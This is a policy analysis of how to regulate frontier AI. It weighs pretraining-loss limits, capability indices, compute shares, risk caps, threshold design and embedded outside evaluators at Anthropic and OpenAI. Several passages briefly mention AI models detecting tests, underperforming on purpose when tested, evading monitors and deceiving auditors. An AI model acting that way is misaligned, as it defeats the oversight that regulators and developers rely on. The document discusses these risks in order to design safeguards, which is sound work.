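Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage of the proposal. Developers would commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Pachocki's example is a successor to today's monitoring of a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow the first.

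Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Over the same range, current methods of checking a model's behaviour will probably work less well, and models will probably get better at detecting tests. Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree, before anyone uses such models, on how to evaluate them and how to look for flaws in the argument that they are safe.

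A developer can usually meet the duties of an upper tier by spending money. Under Pachocki's limits, it would have to wait for a scientific advance, which nobody can schedule. Crossing the line legitimately would therefore be much harder than crossing an ordinary threshold, and developers would have a stronger reason to change their measured number instead.

OpenAI employees said on the day of publication that this was not yet a specific proposal. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that it does not say who would judge whether a developer has crossed a limit or reached a milestone. They still support it, provided a reasonable third party does the judging.

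### A steeper fall since early 2026

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. From 0.76, a developer at the new pace would reach 0.70 in

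(0.76 − 0.70) ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.38 years,

which is under five months. At the old pace it would have taken about two years and nine months. If developers agreed on a limit at 0.70, they might have only a few months to choose a milestone and a judge.

The steeper line depends on the few models trained since February, so the exact ratio could easily change. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small.

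### What a loss limit would miss

Kaplan's reply uses OpenAI's own loss figures. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports these figures together with the models' scores on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many tests into a single score.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
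| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, and much of the difference in their scores comes from reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss roughly indicates the least a model can do, but not the most.

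The result does not depend on Anthropic's choice of tests. Epoch AI's public index scores GPT-4.5 at 137 (likely range 131 to 139) and o3 at 147 (144 to 149). On that index, OpenAI's best models rose from 126 for the first GPT-4 to 152 for GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while their loss barely changed. A loss limit would have missed most of that progress, though it would catch more now because pretraining has been improving quickly again since early 2026.

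A developer near the limit would want its loss to look worse. Japanese carmakers had to sell heavier cars to get an easier fuel target, but Kaplan thinks a developer could raise its loss at almost no cost, by changing technical details of training without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example in which a developer trains a model never to write the letter Z. Whenever a Z came up in the test, the model would give the right token zero probability, so its average loss would be infinite even though it was still extremely capable.

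Auditors would notice a missing letter, but subtler changes may be hard to distinguish from ordinary engineering. For example, a company might have a good technical reason to switch to predicting several tokens at once. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps briefly retrain the model to bring out any ability the company has hidden. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most alternatives, unless a developer deliberately sabotages it. A binding limit would give developers a reason to sabotage it.

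The limit might also make models more dangerous. A company that could not improve its pretrained model would probably do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make a model depart from what people intend. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. That evidence does not show that a loss limit would lead to more flawed environments. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to use reinforcement learning wherever it works. But they would have to use any computing they could not devote to pretraining elsewhere, so some shift toward reinforcement learning seems likely.

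Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, describes another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies would spend the wait finding better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues call such unused progress an overhang. If methods improved threefold a year and a limit lasted 18 months, a developer would come out of it able to get

3<sup>1.5</sup> ≈ 5.2

times as much from the same chips, and anyone who stole the methods could use them at once. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining methods too. They argue that delay is still worthwhile unless faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained.

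### Comparing companies that split text differently

Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, according to Davidmanheim. Shorter tokens are each easier to predict, so Anthropic's loss per token is lower for reasons unrelated to ability.

Suppose two models give exactly the same probability to a 1,000-word text, with a total loss of 1,170. One developer splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800. Their losses per token are

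1,170 ÷ 1,300 = 0.90 and 1,170 ÷ 1,800 = 0.65.

A limit of 0.70 would forbid the second model, while the first would still be far from the limit. Dividing by the number of characters removes the difference, and OpenAI employees agreed that an adjustment like this would be easy. OpenAI's own series may also need one, because GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently than GPT-4 does. If OpenAI did not correct for this, part of the flat stretch before 2026 could be a result of that change.

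Choosing the test text is harder. OpenAI measures loss on text from its own codebase, which it can hardly share with rivals. Anthropic uses different data and units, and Kaplan warns that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare a shared text. The text would have to stay secret so that no model trained on it. It would also have to cover more than code, because a model trained mainly on biology papers might predict software badly and still help someone make a weapon.

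### One score from many tests

A capability index measures the finished model, including what it learned from reinforcement learning. The best known is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many benchmarks on a single scale.

A simple average of test results would not work, because companies test their models on different benchmarks and some benchmarks are much harder than others. The index instead uses item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. In its standard form, a model with capability *C* taking a benchmark of difficulty *D* should get a share of the questions right equal to

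1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>),

where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer looks for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results together. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, part of an unofficial digest of Anthropic's documents, notes that this can place a model that has taken only some of the tests.

If *a* is 0.1 and the difficulty is 140, a model at 130 should score 27 per cent, one at 140 should score 50 per cent and one at 150 should score 73 per cent. On an easier benchmark, with a difficulty of 110, models at 150 and 160 should score 98 and 99 per cent, so the test hardly distinguishes them. An index therefore needs a steady supply of harder tests. That supply may run short, because Kinniment and colleagues found that research abilities are getting harder to measure.

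Epoch AI's scale assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The zero and the size of a point are conventions, as they are for temperature scales. Nobody has shown that a ten-point increase adds the same amount of danger everywhere on the scale.

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method for its own use. Its version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones, according to the digest's page *Epoch AI*. Few results connect the two sets of benchmarks, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version and 147 on Epoch AI's, so a law with a threshold of 148 would cover it only if the law used Anthropic's version. The law would have to specify which version applies and what happens when the method changes, as Epoch AI's has. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology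 to use a Bayesian model* presents a new method that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

### Duties that rise with the score

The uncertainty in capability scores is a strong reason not to make all oversight depend on one threshold. In Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 152, with a likely range of 149 to 157. If outside testing were required for models scoring 152 or higher, the company and the regulator could argue indefinitely about whether GPT-5.2 needed it.

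A legislature could instead require 100 hours of outside testing for each point above 140. GPT-5.2 would need 1,200 hours at its estimated score, 900 at the bottom of its range and 1,700 at the top. The dispute would then be about how much testing to require, not whether to require it, and a developer that held its model back by a point would avoid only 100 hours. These figures are invented. Some duties, such as getting permission before release, would still need a sharp cutoff.

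A starting point fixed at a score of 140 would soon cover many models. In Epoch AI's data, o1 was the first to pass it, in December 2024, and 35 models and versions had passed it a year later. A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time, but the added models may be mediocre ones from inefficient developers. A model that scores 140 has roughly the general ability of o1, whoever built it, so the legislature would only have to decide whether that ability still calls for testing.

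A general score can still miss a specific danger. A model that is excellent at designing viruses and poor at everything else would score badly, so the index could not replace separate tests for the most dangerous abilities. Like the result of any test of a finished model, the score is also available only after training. And a company could train its model to do badly on the tests. Customers would notice if the model became worse at everything, but not if it failed only when it detected a test. *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's August proposals, recommends including some private benchmarks, which would make such cheating harder.

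### Minimum shares of compute

The same proposals also tie duties to an index, though the duties concern how a company uses its chips. For example, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a company should use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for transparent safety work. The government would measure the capability of frontier models and adjust these minimum shares accordingly.

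If government minimums committed 95 per cent of chips to specified uses, a company with 100,000 chips would have 5,000 left for everything else, including secret work on more capable models. This limit would slow pretraining, reinforcement learning and research on new methods, so the company could not avoid it by shifting between them. But if its stock grew to a million chips, it would have 50,000 left, half its original stock, unless the government raised the minimums.

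Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. Lifland and colleagues would avoid this problem by requiring companies to publish, with limited exceptions, all the code and results from the 25 per cent. A company has little reason to pass off capability research as safety research if its rivals can read the results. Auditors would still need extensive access to check how the company used its other chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes a snapshot of how it allocates its compute, and Anthropic plans to let embedded outside evaluators monitor such figures.

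As an alternative to minimum shares, Lifland and colleagues would let companies use a model for AI research only after a delay, perhaps nine months, from the end of its training. This replaces a measure of capability with a date, which is much easier to check. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a similar delay, counted in days, for internal models that could advance the frontier.

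### Limits on assessed risk

Lifland and colleagues describe all these measures as imperfect proxies for risk, and would ideally regulate risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate the danger each company creates, and the law would set a maximum. Their example of a limit is a less than 1 per cent chance per month of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

Unlike a limit on compute or capability, a risk limit would reward a company for choosing a safer method, even one that needed ten times as much compute. It would also let a company build a more capable model if it had a strong case that the model was safe.

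The example is less strict than it sounds. A company that ran a 1 per cent risk every month for a year would run a total risk of

1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.11, or 11 per cent.

For five such companies with unrelated risks, the total would be about 45 per cent. A real law would need a far lower figure that covered the whole industry.

The assessors' estimates would also be hard to check. If they put a company's risk of causing a catastrophe at 0.5 per cent a month and the true figure was 2 per cent, there would still be a 78 per cent chance of a year without one. Lifland and colleagues accept that this option is less robust to a malicious or incompetent government because such estimates are subjective. Although METR had unusually good access for its assessment of Anthropic, researchers at both organisations were still significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

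### How the measures compare

| Measure | When it can be known | What it misses | How a developer could game it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Better methods; computing used after training | Stop just short of the line, or count selectively | Auditors with company records; the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical check |
| Pretraining loss | Roughly before training, precisely by the end of pretraining | Reinforcement learning, tools and longer reasoning | Make the figure worse without weakening the model | Auditors who can run the pretrained model on a shared text |
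| Index score | After training | Narrow dangerous skills; abilities that better prompting would reveal | Train the model to fail tests | Any evaluator for a released model; evaluators with special access for an internal one |
| Assessed risk | After assessors have studied the model and the company | Dangers the assessors did not think of | Withhold evidence, or find lenient assessors | Other assessors with the same access |

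The measures available earliest are the least informative about danger, so a regulator that wants both early notice and accuracy needs more than one. Loss and an index score would have complemented each other for OpenAI's models, because GPT-4.5 would have stood out on loss and o3 on the index.

Kaplan and Pachocki hold similar positions on this, since Pachocki's limits were always meant to include "other measurements". Kaplan supports sharing loss data and would add an index score, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The evasion tests come closest to Pachocki's milestone, because developers can hardly claim to monitor a model that can evade their monitors whenever it tries.

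Kaplan also wants auditors embedded in the companies to verify these figures for models that outsiders cannot use. The auditors would need the right to give a regulator the full evidence. Anthropic's wish to keep such evidence from its rivals is a reason to withhold it from the public, but not from an agency that must decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

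## Rules that keep oversight continuous across a threshold

A better measure of capability would help regulators put models in the right tier, but developers could still stop just short of a threshold, and safeguards could still arrive months late. Legislators can also change the rules around the threshold. Few of these changes have a track record in AI, so the case for most of them relies on experience in other fields and on arithmetic.

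### Duties that begin below the line

A law can give every developer of general-purpose models a few basic duties, such as registering each model, reporting serious incidents and saying how much compute the next training run will use. This shrinks the jump in burden at the line but reduces avoidance only modestly. In the notch model, moving $1 million of a $4 million burden below the line narrows the range of firms that stop at the line from 2 units to √3, or about 1.73.

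The larger benefit of basic duties is that the regulator learns who is approaching the threshold and can book evaluators before the model exists, which narrows the timing gap. The duties achieve nothing, though, if nobody reads the forms. The form should also be short, because every developer bears the cost of filing. As a hypothetical example, if filing costs $20,000 a year and 2,000 developers have to do it, they spend $40 million a year, mostly on describing harmless models.

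A legislature can also split the upper tier's duties into several small steps. No firm then gains much by dropping below any one step, though more firms are close enough to a step to do so. The EU and California both start with disclosure and reserve heavier duties for the top, which is the wrong order for closing a timing gap because heavier duties can take longer to prepare for. A developer can publish a document in weeks but may need most of a year to protect its weights against theft. If its models gain two points a month on a capability index, it has to start work on a nine-month safeguard 18 points before the threshold, but can wait until 2 points before it to start a one-month report. Small steps also give firms and officials more boundaries to dispute, and a model that gains 12 points in one release can cross two steps at once.

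A safety margin requires the upper tier's safeguards at a set distance below the line. On paper this is just a lower line, and developers may bunch below it too. But a developer that stops just short of the margin is still well short of the dangerous level. The margin has to cover the progress a developer makes while it builds the safeguards, plus any error in the test:

margin = points gained per month × months to build + points by which the test may read low.

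If the score rises 2 points a month, building takes six months, and the test may understate the score by 6 points, the margin should be 18 points.

Nobody knows the last term well. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. A warning gives less notice than its designers intended if well-informed groups can disagree about whether it has gone off. A wider margin makes up for this by requiring expensive safeguards on weaker models, so a developer whose models never get past 140 could pay for security designed for 150.

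### More than one way into the upper tier

A law with several triggers, any one of which is enough, narrows both the measurement gap and the avoidance gap, because a developer has to stay below all of them to escape. The objection is that more triggers bring in more harmless systems. Suppose 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and each of three triggers misses 20 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly covers 5 per cent of the rest. One trigger covers 8 dangerous models and about 10 harmless ones. If the triggers' errors are unrelated, all three together cover nearly all 10 dangerous models, but also

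190 × (1 − 0.95³) ≈ 27 harmless ones.

The actual trade-off is probably worse, because the errors are correlated. For example, a small company with an unusually efficient method can stay under both a compute threshold and a spending threshold. A regulator could ease the burden by giving each newly covered model a short outside test and immediately exempting the harmless ones.

The power to designate a model below the line, which the European Commission already has, closes the measurement gap for any dangerous model that officials notice. It also makes avoidance a gamble. A firm that shrinks to escape a cost of *F*, and then has a chance *p* of being designated anyway, gains by shrinking only if

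*d*² < (1 − *p*)*F*.

With *F* at 4 and an even chance of designation, the range of firms that stop falls from 2 units to 1.41.

But honest developers face the same uncertainty. A start-up that cannot tell whether an official will move it into the upper tier may delay a product or pay for legal advice it doesn't need, and a hostile official could use the power against a company for unrelated reasons. Published criteria, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal would reduce these problems but not remove them. An agency may also fail to use the power, or use it too late. If it designates a dangerous model only after release, it closes the measurement gap but creates a timing gap, because the model was released before the stricter rules applied.

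Averaging a company's figures over time makes them harder to manipulate, and the Basel Committee has proposed it for banks that shrink every December. Averaging suits users, revenue and staff, but it delays a fast-growing company's entry into a higher tier, as it did for Silicon Valley Bank. If a developer's users double each quarter from 10 million to 80 million, the year's average is only 37.5 million, which is below a threshold of 50 million. A law could avoid this delay by using the latest figure to decide who enters the tier and the average to decide who leaves.

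The other rule is to count affiliated companies together, as California does with revenue, so that a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting itself up. Officials then have to trace ownership, and may group start-ups whose only connection is a shared investor.

### Leaving the tier and changing supervisors

A keep-in rule stops a developer from escaping its duties whenever its figures fall below the threshold, but a permanent one, like the "once in, always in" rule for American factories, gives firms more reason never to cross it. A company that expects to spend two years above the threshold but would be regulated for ten faces five times the compliance costs.

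An earned exit keeps most of the protection with less burden on the developer. A developer could leave the upper tier once an outside tester had confirmed, with safeguards switched off, that every model it still held was below the threshold, and a year had passed without a reversal. Taking a dangerous model out of service while keeping its weights would not be enough. The rule fails for models with published weights, because keeping the developer in the upper tier does nothing about copies held by others.

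Thresholds also need updating. Bommasani and colleagues want a process that can replace the metric as well as the number, which matters if compute keeps becoming a worse predictor of capability. A schedule announced in advance lets developers plan, though some will plan to avoid the new threshold. Updating can also exempt models from the stricter rules when they are no safer than before. Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. A threshold based on that definition would drop last year's leading model from the upper tier even though its abilities hadn't changed. This keeps the list of models short enough for a small agency to oversee, but a model should have to pass a test for dangerous abilities before it leaves the upper tier.

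None of these rules helps if nobody is in charge on the day a developer changes tiers. Silicon Valley Bank's new supervisory team took 14 months to fill. A law could name one official who remains answerable for the developer until the new team has finished its first full examination, with the old and new teams working together until then. Some staff work would be duplicated. This arrangement works less well when oversight moves from a state to the federal government, because a federal agency can't hold a state official answerable. Congress would instead have to leave the state's rules in force until the federal office was ready to take over.

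### One developer under four designs

Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, shows how these rules combine. Suppose that models become dangerous at 150 on a capability index, and that the law regulates Larkfield according to the strongest model it has in service. That model gains two points a month, rising from 140 on 1 January 2028 to 150 on 1 June and 162 on 1 December. In January 2029 Larkfield withdraws the model to save money, keeps the weights, and serves only a small model that scores 136. In April it puts a large model that scores 164 into service.

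The upper tier's safeguards take six months to build. Larkfield drops them as soon as the law allows and then needs three months to restore them. It starts work only once a duty is due. Each row of the table adds one rule to the row above it.

| | June 2028 | July–Nov 2028 | Dec 2028 | Jan–March 2029 | April–June 2029 | Months without full safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest model Larkfield holds | 150 | 152–160 | 162 | 162, in storage | 164–168 | |
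| Single line at 150 | None | None | Full | None | None | 12 of 13 |
| Basic duties for everyone | Basic | Basic | Full | Basic | Basic | 12 of 13 |
| Safety margin of 10 points | Basic | Full | Full | Basic | Basic | 7 of 13 |
| Keep-in rule with an earned exit | Basic | Full | Full | Full | Full | 1 of 13 |

Under the single line, Larkfield has full safeguards for one month out of thirteen. Basic duties do not change that total, but the regulator now gets incident reports and can anticipate the crossing. With the margin, the safeguards are due on 1 January 2028, at a score of 140. Larkfield is in breach for the next six months, but for five of them its model is still below the dangerous level. The keep-in rule covers the winter and spring. Without it, thieves could have copied a dangerous model from storage in the winter, and Larkfield would have spent the spring rebuilding the safeguards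 it had dismantled.

June remains uncovered because a 10-point margin gives Larkfield only five months. A 12-point margin would cover June if the test is accurate. If the test reads 6 points low, Larkfield doesn't appear to reach 140 until 1 April and finishes its safeguards on 1 October, which leaves four months uncovered even with all three rules. An 18-point margin would cover those months too. But with that margin and an accurate test, Larkfield would finish its safeguards three months before it needed them, and a developer that stopped at 135 would have paid for safeguards it never needed.

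### Evaluators who are already inside

Under each of these designs, evaluators still look closely only after an event, such as a score or a release. The alternative is standing access, in which outside evaluators work inside the company all the time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators already inside the company can narrow the timing gap and may notice an ability that a scheduled test would miss.

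METR tried a partial form of continuous oversight in early 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models during a four-week window, whether or not they were about to release anything. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic started by giving six METR staff this access in October, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

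The six METR employees have company equipment, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk team. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, the architecture of its models, because evaluators also work with its rivals. The six must be walled off from the rest of METR. METR can publish its analyses without permission, but Anthropic can require it to remove information in categories agreed beforehand. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic also decides what falls into those categories. METR can still tell the public how much access it had.

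*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published a month later, announced narrower arrangements at OpenAI. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, has six people there for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

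| | What it may see | What it may publish | What it may have to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what the company's own risk team sees | Analyses of risks, incidents and safeguards | Information in agreed categories |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, training records and monitoring records from one large run | Its findings, perhaps after a delay | Confidential information |
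| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data and flagged behaviour | Two reports, including how redactions affected them | Confidential information; staff remarks that OpenAI will not confirm and Apollo cannot establish itself |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning; selected alignment tests | A report on released models, listing any access OpenAI refused | Confidential information; all results on internal-only models |
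| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Some findings as the work goes on | Not spelled out; the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised in September. Safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce agrees about its own access, which *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes as "not comparable" to an employee's.

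The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because the Hugging Face break-in began during internal use. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority will read them, but no regulator has a right to a copy. A six-week assessment also has the same weakness as a scheduled test, because the assessors will not see models that OpenAI trains after it ends.

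A company's formal rights do not reliably predict how it will behave. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, although the review was unflattering. The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to the company's safeguards. Two weeks later Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's assessment of AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. A law setting minimum shares of compute for safety work would depend on that kind of check.

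### Bank examiners and the risk of capture

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside the largest banks. Both see confidential records and can notice trouble before the public does. But bank examiners have legal authority, so a bank can't choose or dismiss them, whereas OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily. Even legal authority may not be enough, since Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors found its main weaknesses but hesitated to act.

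Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and too many ties to the industry. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that financial auditors could not work under such conditions. The criticism came a month before Anthropic described the contract, which gives METR firmer rights to publish but no power to stop anything.

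An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill can be captured without bribery. It has a reason to be polite even if nobody asks it to be, and it has more to lose the longer it stays. During the assessment of AI research, one member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict check that person's work. Bot Mutiny also reports METR's own warning that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

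Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Conflicts over who pays the evaluator are harder to prevent. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment of AI research, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, but Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations. Anthropic would prefer a pooled fund or public money, and aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators. Having several evaluators would also help, because a company would find it awkward to dismiss one that criticised it while the others were watching.

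Independent evaluators still need a sound method. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verification is premature because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Even if an evaluator had perfect access, outsiders would have to take its judgement on trust. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test the developer's specific safety claims, to make such judgements easier to check. It also warns that this may achieve little if the findings don't influence the company's decisions.

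Standing access still requires a threshold, because somebody has to decide which companies need it. Placing six evaluators at each of ten companies would take 60 people, which is feasible, but doing the same at 300 companies would take 1,800, and few people have the skills.

### Audits that grow with the company

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of audit, which offer a way to share out that expertise. They would make the lowest level the baseline for frontier AI in general, and the second a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. At the second level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. A developer moving up a level would already have auditors who knew the company, so the change would be smaller than going from no audit to a full one.

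The proposal also combines standing access for auditors with reviews triggered by specific events. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance at intervals, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily. They would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when one of them stopped being true. If an auditor had approved a model's safeguards on the assumption that it could not browse the internet, the approval would end the day the developer connected it.

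This would be expensive, and constant lapses could leave companies unsure whether they were in good standing. Auditors might respond by writing assumptions so broad that nothing would break them. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise, and they propose a body to audit the auditors.

The levels measure how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is. A company with weak safeguards could pass a thorough examination of its honesty, provided it admitted to them. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels, so a law that tied audit levels to capability would require audits nobody could perform just as models became good enough to deceive their auditors. Until researchers develop methods for these audits, a regulator facing such a model would have to rely on other means, such as tighter security, limits on its use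 or refusing permission to release it.
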